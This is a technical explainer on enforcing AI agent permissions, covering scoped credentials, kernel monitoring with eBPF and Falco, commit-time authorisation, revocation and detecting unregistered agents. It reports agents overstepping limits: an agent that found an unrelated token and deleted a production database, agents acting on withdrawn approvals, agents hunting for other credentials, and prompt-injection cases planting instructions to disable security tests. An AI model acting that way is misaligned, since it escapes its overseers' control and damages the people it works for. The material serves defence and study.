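# Enforcing AI agent permissions at runtime: system-call monitoring with Falco and its limits

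## What a credential settles and what it leaves open

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses each step and a surrounding program, usually called the harness, carries it out. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a command, change a file or contact a service. The harness executes the tool call and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another request. A coding agent can edit files and run tests this way for a long time without anyone approving the individual steps.

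Organisations limit what agents may do mostly with methods they already use for employees and ordinary software. They issue the agent a credential, meaning a token, key or signed document that lets it prove who it is or what it may access, and their services check it before responding. Runtime enforcement also checks what the agent does while it runs, to report or stop any action that breaks the organisation's policy, its stated rules on what the agent may do. On Linux, much of this happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, running programs and network connections. Falco is one of the tools that work there. It is an open-source monitor that compares kernel events with a set of rules and raises alerts.

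A second check is needed because a credential check can establish only that an agent has access to a system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, states, "A runtime credential is not task authority". An agent may hold a valid credential and still not be authorized to do most of what it allows.

### From registration to a service call

Suppose a company has a coding agent that works on one repository, a store of source code and its history. Company policy allows the agent to edit the repository but not to change system configuration, the files that determine how the machine behaves. Linux keeps most of these files in the /etc directory. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a parser.

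The governed path is the approved route by which the company registers an agent, gives it credentials and sends its requests through policy checks. It starts before the agent runs, when somebody enters the agent in a registry. In *Beyond Human Identity*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Mukhija and Gupta (2026) say the entry should name a business owner, a purpose, the agent's tools and the kinds of data it may access. The entry doesn't grant any access itself, but it provides a record that later checks can compare the agent with.

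When the agent starts, it has to prove that it is the agent in the registry. It can do this with a workload identity, which belongs to the running program rather than the person who launched it. Mukhija and Gupta ask for a separate identity for every agent, because agents that share a team's key look identical in the logs, and an agent that uses its developer's login looks like the developer.

In OpenAI's account, the developer's request becomes a task token that ties a purpose and a scope to the agent and the developer. The harness exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each valid for a short time and only for a particular resource and action. The exchange lets the company refuse access before the agent holds a usable credential.

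For the repository, the credential might be a GitHub installation access token. The requester can limit it to specific repositories, up to 500, and to specific permissions. The token expires after an hour and can never carry a permission that the underlying app lacks. If the request doesn't specify permissions, the token gets every permission the app has.

When the agent sends its fix, the harness attaches the token to the request. GitHub checks that the token is genuine, is within its one-hour lifetime, and covers this repository and this kind of operation. A larger company may put a gateway between the agent and GitHub. This server receives the agent's requests, checks them against policy and forwards the acceptable ones. Mukhija and Gupta divide that work between a policy decision point, which evaluates the request, and a policy enforcement point, which applies the decision before the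 call goes through.

A credential works until it expires or someone revokes it. OpenAI warns that revoking a credential and stopping an agent are separate operations. Ending the task may not disable a token that another service already holds, and revoking the token does not stop a command that the agent has already started.

Little of this machinery is new. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply existing standards for workload identity and OAuth 2.0, and defines no new protocol. OAuth 2.0 is a family of specifications that lets one application get limited access to another on a user's behalf. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, has since adopted the draft under a different name, so the details may still change. The general process seems fairly settled, though, with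 an agent proving its identity, receiving a narrow, short-lived credential, and presenting it to request access.

### Where the credential stops helping

Even if all of that works as designed, the agent can still do three kinds of things the company did not want, each for a different reason.

The token can allow more than the task requires. The developer asked only for a parser fix, but a token that lets the agent write to the repository also lets it change the security tests. OpenAI's guide describes a very similar case, in which the repository contains text with instructions to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. If the agent followed them, every resulting change would reach GitHub with a valid token. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions before they take effect, gives the more extreme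 example of a calendar assistant with administrator rights over a company's whole office suite.

A credential's scope can also become outdated. Mukhija and Gupta describe a procurement agent that has permission at 9:00 a.m. to buy cloud capacity for a project the company cancels by 11:30. The approval is still valid even though the reason for it is gone. One solution is to recheck permission at each action, provided the check has access to the changed facts.

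A different problem arises on the developer's own machine, where a harness can execute shell commands and change local files, usually with the rights of the user who started it. Suppose the parser fix fails its tests because the machine allows too few open files, and the agent decides to raise the limit by adding a small file under /etc. If the developer has administrator rights and the agent runs with them, the command succeeds. No request leaves the machine, so nothing reaches the gateway or GitHub, and the token plays no part. Linux does check file permissions, but against the user account, which is allowed to make this change. Ordinary file permissions can't hold an agent to stricter rules when it acts through the same account.

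Nothing in that story requires an attacker. Errico uses the term "intent drift" for the pattern in which an agent's reading of its task expands through individually plausible steps, so that a request to fix a bug turns into changes to authentication code, dependencies and security settings. He also describes agents that, when refused access, look for other credentials instead of reporting the problem. He offers these as illustrations and doesn't measure how often they happen, but they explain why a company might worry about a well-meaning, properly registered agent.

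An unsanctioned agent never joins the governed path. For example, a colleague might download another coding agent, run it on the same machine and let it use a personal key already stored there. That agent has no registry entry or task token, and its requests bypass the gateway. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, which Mukhija and Gupta cite, found that 51 per cent of organisations had no clear ownership for AI identities and 16 per cent did not track the creation of new AI credentials. Neither figure counts unsanctioned agents, and the second probably understates the difficulty, because the colleague's agent creates no new credential and would go unnoticed even in a company that tracks every new one.

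### Four places to check an action

Most proposals put the check at the gateway, the tool call, the kernel or the credential issuer. Errico compares the first three.

| Place of the check | Information available there | What it misses | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential issuer | The agent's identity, the person behind the task, the scope of the request | Everything the agent does once it holds the credential | The credential |
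| Gateway or service | Each request that arrives, with its parameters | Local files, shell commands, connections by another route | The request |
| Tool call, inside the harness | The action, the user's original instruction and the session so far | Actions by code that does not pass through the harness's checks | The tool call, before it runs |
| Kernel of the machine | Files, programs and network connections of every process on that machine | The purpose of the action and the content of encrypted traffic | A single operation, such as creating a file |

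A reviewer, human or automatic, could compare the instruction "fix the parser" with the proposed action at the tool call, where both appear, and notice that a file under /etc has little to do with a parser. But one tool call often leads to many more actions. If the model asks the harness to run the project's test script, the tool call contains the script's name. The script may then start a dozen programs that open hundreds of files, without making any further tool calls through the harness. An unsanctioned agent also brings its own harness, which lacks the company's checks.

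By contrast, everything the script does to a file or a network connection goes through the kernel, whichever program makes the request. But the kernel receives only a request to open a certain path or connect to a certain address, without the user's instruction. The semantic gap is the difference between that record and what the action means for the task. For example, "email the report to the finance team" and "email the customer list to a stranger" can both reach the kernel as requests to open a file and send encrypted data to the same mail server.

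Errico rates kernel checks highest for resistance to bypass and lowest for insight into meaning, and concludes that they can enforce flat prohibitions but cannot decide cases that depend on context. He would use them as a backstop behind a gateway or a check in the harness. His ratings are one designer's judgements, and he reports no measurements to support them. The bypass rating also assumes that the kernel is sound and that the agent runs on the monitored machine. When a vendor hosts the agent, it runs on the vendor's kernel, so the customer has to rely on whatever checks the vendor offers.

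OpenAI describes a similar division of labour among sources of evidence. Gateway records show which action the agent attempted and with what authority, machine records show the agent's state at that moment, and harness records help explain the purpose. An investigator needs some way to join the three.

### System calls and the two kinds of kernel hook

Linux programs must go through the kernel to use a disk or a network card, and each request to the kernel is a system call. When the coding agent adds its file under /etc, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a small program that makes system calls to create the file and then write text to it. Starting each program also takes a system call, named execve.

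This chain also produces a process tree. A process is a running program, and the kernel records which process started which. Here the program doing the writing descends from the shell, which descends from the harness. The tree matters for attribution, which means linking a process to a particular agent, session and responsible person, because the developer and the agent share a user account. A rule that forbade the account to write under /etc would also stop the developer from installing updates. Applying the rule only to descendants of the harness would avoid this problem.

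A container gives a firmer boundary. It is a group of processes for which the kernel restricts the visible files, processes and network connections, as if the group had its own machine. These processes still share the host machine's kernel, so a monitor on the host can follow system calls inside every container. If the agent has its own container, activity from that container is a fairly good proxy for the agent's activity.

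To observe all this, a monitor needs code inside the kernel, which used to mean changing the kernel's source or loading a module that could crash the machine. eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. According to *eBPF Documentation*, only privileged processes may load these programs by default, and a verifier examines each one before it loads and rejects any that could crash the system or fail to finish. The verifier does not judge whether a program's purpose is good. Once loaded, an eBPF program runs each time execution reaches its hook, a chosen point in the kernel.

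What the program can do depends on which hook it uses. A tracepoint is a marked spot in the kernel's code to which an administrator can attach a function. Desnoyers's *Using the Linux Kernel Tracepoints* explains that the kernel calls the function when it reaches that spot, then continues from there when the function ends. The function can copy out details such as the file's path and the process number, but it does not return a decision on whether to allow the call. Even a function attached at the very start of a system call, before the file exists, can therefore only observe the call.

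A Linux Security Modules (LSM) hook works differently because the kernel uses its result to decide whether to allow an operation. The LSM framework entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. Smalley, Fraser and Vance explain in *Linux Security Modules* that the framework places calls to hook functions at critical points in the kernel, where security modules can perform access control, but adds no protection by itself. For the hook that covers creating a regular file, the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development* specifies that a return value of 0 means permission is granted. If any module returns an error, the kernel stops the operation and passes the error to the program that asked for the file.

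eBPF programs can attach to these hooks as well as to tracepoints. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) includes an example in which a program watches for attempts to change the access rights on a part of a process's memory. If the memory lies in the heap, the region from which a process draws working space as it runs, the program returns the code -EPERM, for "operation not permitted", and the change does not happen. A comment in the same example mentions the alternative of writing a record for auditors and letting the change proceed. An LSM hook can therefore serve either purpose, while a tracepoint can serve only the second.

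Detection means recording or reporting that an action broke a rule, without stopping it. Enforcement means refusing the action before it takes effect, or ending the process that attempts it. If an agent tries to create a file under /etc, a monitor on a tracepoint raises an alert, but the file is still created. A rule at the LSM hook blocks the file's creation and returns an error message that the agent can reason about.

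Ending the process falls between alerting and refusing. A program that reads alerts can kill the agent within moments, which prevents the next step but may come too late to stop the one that set off the alert. This hardly matters for the file under /etc, which the developer can delete, but it matters a great deal if the agent has just sent customer records to an outside address. Errico bases his argument for checking before execution on effects of that kind. Refusal has its own risk, because a mistaken refusal breaks work that the company wanted done and the agent may then try to get around it, whereas a mistaken alert takes up someone's attention.

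### Would tighter credentials and isolation be enough?

A security engineer could reasonably object that all this treats a symptom. On this view, the agent can write to /etc because the company let it run on a developer's machine with administrator rights. The engineer would instead run it in a disposable virtual machine or container that holds only a copy of the repository, keep the developer's keys outside, and allow network traffic only to the gateway. The agent's token would let it propose changes but not merge them, and the repository itself would reject edits to the security tests. The agent could still write to /etc, but only on a machine that will be deleted in an hour.

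Most of the material for this argument comes from OpenAI's guide, although OpenAI also recommends monitoring. In the guide's coding example, the manipulated agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the limits on its authority keep the proposal out of production. Errico also concedes much of the argument, accepting that even perfect checking at the moment of action fails when the agent's identity carries too much power. Monitoring also takes effort, because somebody has to write the rules, keep them current and read the alerts. A company that has removed the dangerous powers has fewer alerts to read.

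The argument is strong for a registered agent whose work fits inside a sealed environment, where a monitor has little to do except confirm that the environment stays sealed. A monitor helps even less when a token's scope is too wide, because a bad edit to the parser and a good one make the same system call on the same file. Narrower tokens and repository rules work better for that problem.

Isolation protects only against the agents that somebody isolated, and the colleague's unsanctioned agent is running outside, on the ordinary machine, with an ordinary user's keys. Some legitimate tasks also need the real machine, such as finding out why a program fails only on that computer. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives, so tight limits can make the problem of unsanctioned agents worse. A container is itself a set of restrictions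 that the kernel enforces, so anyone who relies on one has already accepted enforcement in the kernel and is arguing about how much more of it to have.

The weight of the objection depends largely on where a company's agents run. Kernel monitoring is a modest extra for a company that keeps every agent in a sealed environment and can be confident that there are no others, but it may be the only check between an agent and the machine's configuration if developers start agents on their own laptops.

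## Checking permission again at each action

After a company issues a credential to an agent, it can check permissions again each time the agent tries to act. The procurement agent that still had approval to buy capacity for a cancelled project needs this check. So does an agent that hidden instructions have steered towards a new goal, because its credential is still valid.

### Approvals that lapse before the agent acts

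An agent often relies on an approval long after reading it, and in between it may plan, run tests or hand part of the work to another agent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release under a single approval, which the owner withdraws before the agent publishes. A service that checks only whether the release is the same will still publish it, because the software, its destination and its specification have not changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, a type of flaw much older than AI agents.

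Shipped products have also acted on outdated approvals. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In five of them, the product relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command in a different directory. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

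The proposed remedy, commit-time authorisation, moves the check to the moment when a change becomes permanent. The component that makes the change, which could be a database or a code-hosting service, must first find a complete justification for exactly that change. A justification has up to five parts:

- a grant, meaning a live approval that names this exact change;
- premises, the outside facts the approval relied on, such as the version of a file;
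- dependencies, the steps that had to finish first, such as a review;
- a binding, which ties the approved operation, target and content to the request;
- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work.

Every policy must require the grant and the binding, and it may also require the other parts. All the required parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live. A service that checks each part separately finds a live grant (from approval 3) and a current version (from approval 4) and makes the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

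The check and the write also have to happen as one indivisible step, for instance inside a single database transaction. Otherwise someone can withdraw the approval between the two. Santos-Grueiro tested a client that reread both the approval and the ticket just before writing. It caught approvals withdrawn before the reread, but it made the unauthorised change in all 15 runs where the approval was withdrawn afterwards.

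A single transaction is hard to arrange when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a single-use grant for the exact change with an expiry time, and the ticket service uses it up when it writes the change. A little of the original problem remains, because a reservation stays valid until it expires even if the approval behind it is withdrawn. The experiments used expiry windows of between 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds.

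### Would the model notice by itself?

The extra check would matter less if agents reliably noticed when an approval no longer held. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, with a prompt that allowed each change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a plain notice, or had a status tool it could query. The table shows how often the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change when the service had no commit-time check. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.

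| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column makes the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 cases their ordinary tools couldn't have revealed the change. In the other 14, they could have found the change by reading, but GPT-5.6 Sol still finished without authority in 8 and Sonnet in 9. A notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Even an agent that checks diligently can lose its approval just after its last check.

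There were no unauthorised changes with the commit-time check, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. Another test showed how the check affected legitimate work. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed historical bugs in a software library and tried to publish the result to production. When the owner silently revoked approval and the release service did not check for it, all 12 releases went out, and all passed the software tests. With the check, the service published the 12 releases that had valid approval and refused those whose approval had been revoked. After the refusals, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 cases and stopped in the other. The release instructions had named that fallback, so it is unclear whether the agents would have found an acceptable alternative unaided.

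Checking permission again adds little delay. The decision took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than with a more direct authoriser enforcing the same policy, out of around 50 milliseconds for the complete path. Unnecessary refusals are probably a bigger problem. If an approval applies to one version of a whole ticket, an edit to an irrelevant field invalidates it. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and fifteen failed, because the first write had created a new version. Someone also has to list every fact that matters, because the check can't protect against a change in a fact that the policy omits.

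### A separate token for each call

Commit-time authorisation needs the cooperation of the service that makes the change. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead puts its check in front of the agent's tools. Every tool call goes to a policy engine outside the model, which issues a signed token for each call it approves. The token names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the model's declared intent. It also has a lifetime and a call budget, which is the number of times the agent may use it.

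In their sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The engine issues it only if seven conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents after repeated suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments, here the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent, such as paying a bill.
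5. The agent's trust score is high enough, here at least 0.8.
6. The agent already holds any token this one depends on, here the one for reading the balance.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others in the same session.

A gateway then checks the token again before it forwards the call. It verifies the signature, expiry, remaining budget and revocation status, and confirms that the right agent is presenting the token for the right action and resource. An agent can delegate a token to a helper, but only for the same action and resource, and never with a longer lifetime or larger budget.

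The declared intent offers limited protection because the model supplies it, and a manipulated model can declare that a theft is a bill payment. The third condition offers more protection because it checks where the recipient's account number came from. The payment can proceed if the number appears in the user's instruction, but the engine refuses it if the number appears only in a transaction note that the agent read.

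The trust score starts at 0.8 by default and loses 30 per cent of its value at each anomaly, including refusals. A single refusal lowers it to 0.56, too low for the sample banking policy to allow another payment. Three in a row lower it to 0.274 and put the agent in the sandbox. Each normal action restores only 1 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 of them to get from 0.56 back to 0.8. A company that used these settings would need to be fairly sure that its policy rarely refuses legitimate requests.

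Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. They used two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks, and InjecAgent, with 1,054.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
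| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These reductions are large and the drawbacks moderate, and each authorisation step took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written reply, which a check on tools cannot stop. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields not labelled as untrusted.

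The zeros call for some caution because each figure comes from a single run. Both benchmarks also date from 2024, so their attacks weren't designed with AgentCap's rules in mind. The AgentDojo policies drew on descriptions of the user tasks, which a company with open-ended work won't have. Coding agents are even harder to fit into the scheme, because a single shell tool can do almost anything the user account can.

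### Permissions that shrink during a task

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), published by the network and security company Cloudflare, describes a design that covers the network as well as the tools. It starts with a token that expires no later than the task and is sender-constrained, meaning it works only with a secret key. The harness holds the key, which the model never receives, and uses it to sign a proof for each request. Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key.

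The existing standard for such proofs covers a request's web address and method but not its contents. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request before asking for permission, then send that same request. This guards against the mismatch between approved and executed actions described in the twelve OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code advisories where nothing had changed.

At the start of each task, software sets a limit on what the agent may do, based on an approved template and the authority of whoever launched the agent. The harness enforces this limit on tool calls, where it can read the arguments. A network control enforces it on outbound connections, including those from programs that the agent has started. A bug in the harness or a mistake in the network settings should not weaken the other control.

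The limit can only shrink during the task. Silverlock gives the example of a nightly finance agent with a ten-minute limit. The agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. It is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. The policy marks the report as protected, so the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point confirms that the routes to the processor and its support desk are closed. The agent then reads a ledger entry where an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The original limit allowed support cases, but the harness now refuses to open one, and the network control blocks a direct connection to the support desk.

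This handles a case that a fixed token scope would miss, because each step is acceptable by itself and only the sequence is dangerous. However, the design is a reference architecture without measured results. Silverlock expects a broad policy to also block harmless work, and accepts that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised.

### How much an agent can do after revocation

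Suppose a developer sees the coding agent doing something wrong and revokes its access. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting the token until it expires. The number of actions the agent can still take is roughly

actions still possible = action rate × time until access ends.

An agent that acts once every two seconds can take 0.5 × 900 = 450 more actions with a token that has 15 minutes left. With a full hour, it could take 1,800. AgentCap's 30 seconds would be enough for 15 actions, but its budget stops the agent after one.

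A company can shorten the time or limit the number of actions directly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about five minutes, which would cut the figure to 150. It also considers looking up a token's validity at every use. Both options add delay, because short-lived tokens need renewing and each lookup requires an extra network request.

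A call budget limits how many actions an agent can take after revocation, however fast it runs. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that took 100 actions per unit of time. After revocation, it took 6,000 actions with a token that lasted 60 units, 500 when the issuer broadcast the revocation with a delay of 5 units, and 50 with a budget of 50. These results match the formulas exactly because the simulator was built on them, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real systems. With a budget of 50, 2 per cent of actions require contacting the issuer; with a budget of 10, 10 per cent do. Parakhin points out that a budget limits the number of actions but not the damage, and that revocation cannot remove what the agent has already read.

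Access may also last longer than expected after a token is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that the token may already have been used to create another token or start a queued job, and revoking it does not necessarily invalidate the new token or stop the job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" when agents pass tokens down a chain without contacting the issuer.

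Even with one token, a revocation can look complete before it is. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways behind two servers that received revocation notices, then cut the link between one server and its four gateways. That server still stored and acknowledged the notice, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its gateways, however, let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. That proportion reflects how the experimenters divided the calls, not how often such faults occur.

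In a smaller test with a live agent, when the revocation notice reached the gateways, 31 later calls were refused and none had any effect. When the notice did not reach them, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes. The calculation should therefore include the time until the last gateway applies the revocation, and a company needs confirmation from each gateway to know when that happens.

### Actions that never reach the check

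All these designs depend on the action passing through the point where permission is checked. Santos-Grueiro excludes changes that bypass the protected service, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't get around the tool interface, and Silverlock limits the guarantee to traffic that the harness and network control handle. Designers have to make some assumption like this, and the company that installs the design has to make sure it holds.

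Local changes, such as the coding agent's file under /etc, are the clearest exception. A check in the harness can refuse a command that explicitly writes the file. Prempti, which intercepts coding agents' tool calls, would take this approach. Only the kernel can also refuse the write when it comes from a script the agent runs.

A key that the agent finds elsewhere is another exception. In spring 2026, a company temporarily lost its production database because its agent used one. Notebookcheck reports that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in a staging environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The token had been created for managing web domains, but it allowed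 any operation.

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the token was long-lived and covered the customer's whole account. One request was enough to delete the data, and the episode took nine seconds. Railway recovered the data and announced on 1 May that deletions through its API could now be undone for 48 hours (Railway, 2026).

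Neither a short lifetime nor a small call budget on the agent's own token would have helped here, because the agent used a different token. A gateway like AgentCap's could not have blocked the request unless it also controlled the agent's shell commands. Cloudflare's network control could have blocked it only if the agent's traffic had to pass through that control and the task had no legitimate need for Railway's address.

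Railway was the one place the deletion had to go through, whichever key the agent used. A commit-time check there, requiring a live approval for this particular volume, would have refused it. The 48-hour delay is a cruder protection at the same point, but it works without any knowledge of the agent or its task. Changes to files on a developer's laptop don't go through an equivalent service, and a colleague's unsanctioned agent can make them without the company knowing the agent exists.

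## Finding agents that nobody registered

A company can't apply its policy to an agent until it knows the agent is there. Commercial agents are fairly easy to find. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that finds unapproved AI tools and agents on company machines, and Microsoft now says its Defender security software can recognise more than 20 local agents. But an agent can also be a few dozen lines of Python that call a model and run whatever commands it returns. Such a script has no installer or product name, so a list of products won't include it.

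*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that looks for both kinds. It runs every hour and reads only information that Windows already keeps, such as running processes and their connections. It doesn't read prompts or documents. If it finds an unapproved agent, it logs the finding and shows the user a notice to acknowledge, but it never blocks anything.

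### What different agents leave behind

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a machine into six layers: the software's identity (its name, location and publisher's signature), its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files, and Windows' history of programs that have run. They also divide agents and related software into nine classes, which differ in how they are packaged, which process hosts them, how they reach a model and what they keep on disk. The table shows where each class usually leaves its clearest traces.

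| Class | Example | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, processes, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| AI code editors | Cursor | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents inside other editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
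| Software for running models locally | Ollama | All six |
| Agentic browsers | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Agent frameworks | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Processes, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers | Processes, configuration |

MCP servers are small programs that give agents extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

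On the test machine, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script with the same basic behaviour left evidence of only a network connection and a shell. After the script stopped, Windows still had a record that Python had run, but on a developer's machine that is weak evidence of an agent.

### A model connection and a shell

Agent Detector's main rule for home-made agents combines those two traces. It reports a probable agent when a process has a connection to a known model service and a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren. The rule requires both because a chat program can connect to a model service without being able to act on the machine, and a build tool can start a shell without using a model.

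The first condition is hard to check because Windows records which process owns a connection and the numeric address at the other end, but not the name of the service. Agent Detector therefore matches addresses to a catalogue of 184 entries for model services in two ways. Some providers, including Anthropic, publish address ranges reserved for their service, and the detector checks addresses against these. For the others, it checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up and the addresses it received. This method is less reliable because OpenAI, Mistral and others use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites.

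A connection to a reserved range alone triggers the notice. A connection matched through the DNS cache counts as weak evidence until a shell also appears. Other rules check for local model software, MCP servers and settings that redirect an agent to another service.

### The behavioural twin

Security software often catches unknown programs by what they do. An agent talks to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but Canale and Soulis argue that this behaviour isn't enough to identify one. Their example is what they call a behavioural twin, made by changing only the service that an agent's script contacts, such as replacing the model with the public index of Python packages. The result is an ordinary automation script with the same processes, connection pattern and timing as the agent.

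In their notation, β(p) is everything observable about how a program p behaves, and ι(p) is the set of names that identify the program and the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are twins when

β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

A detector f that uses only β must then give f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin. Canale and Soulis admit that this is logically trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly twins, so they tested some.

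The test used 12 synthetic agents. Most kept a connection to a real model service, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to an open shell each time. No model directed them, because the test concerned only the traces they left. For comparison, the test also included nine harmless workloads: three exact twins of synthetic agents, five developer tasks such as installing packages, and a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting for a model service. Each case had 8 seconds to settle and 24 seconds of observation, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The whole set ran five times on one laptop with ordinary user rights and another five times with administrator rights.

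The comparison methods were a list of known product names and two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has an outbound connection on the port used for encrypted web traffic and a shell among its descendants. The broad rule flags any process with both features. The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
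|---|---|---|
| Product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation, giving each rule a false-positive rate of 44 per cent on this small set. On the first author's workstation, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays folders and the desktop. The list of names matched nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product.

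Agent Detector's perfect score as an ordinary user is limited evidence of how well it works. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. An early version wrongly flagged the version-control loop, and a later one missed all four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks. Both faults were fixed after the results were known, so those five cases no longer test the detector independently. Nine harmless workloads are also too few to show how often it would raise false alarms across a whole company. Even if they were a random sample of developers' work, which they aren't, zero alarms out of nine would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 34 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

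### Approval is not a behaviour

The twin argument is strongest against simple rules based on processes and connections. Canale and Soulis accept that richer behavioural evidence might separate real agents from real automation, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its answer or the way a command follows the end of a response. Some evidence supports this. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) trained a classifier to identify particular agents from encrypted traffic without reading its contents. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of 276,417 network flows, also shows bursts of traffic near the start of each step an agent takes. A good enough classifier could perhaps tell an agent from most of the programs that resemble it.

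Falco can't tell from system calls whether the company has approved an agent. If the company approved an employee's agent tomorrow, the agent would go on making exactly the same calls. Approval depends on which agent it is and what the policy says about it, and neither can be read from the agent's behaviour. Rules that look for harmful behaviour raise false alarms of their own, and they would miss an unapproved agent that was doing useful work.

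Agent Detector's own approval test is fairly coarse because it treats a finding as approved if the tool or the service it contacts is on the company's list. If the company has approved Claude Code, a colleague's private copy running on a personal key would pass even though nobody registered it. If the company has approved a model service, any home-made script that uses it would also pass. To catch these cases, the company would have to check each running agent against its registry and report any without an entry.

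### What an hourly scan misses

Locally run models produce no traffic to an outside service. Agent Detector found the synthetic example because its server used Ollama's default port. Both behavioural rules missed this agent because it had no outside connection. Canale and Soulis say they can find local models only on default ports or through the names of known software components.

Agents may also reach a model through a relay, an intermediary that passes requests on under its own address. The detector caught an agent whose settings named an unfamiliar relay, but missed one whose relay appeared neither in the settings nor in the catalogue. The behavioural rules flagged the second agent, but they would have flagged its twin too. The catalogue needs regular updates because new relays keep appearing.

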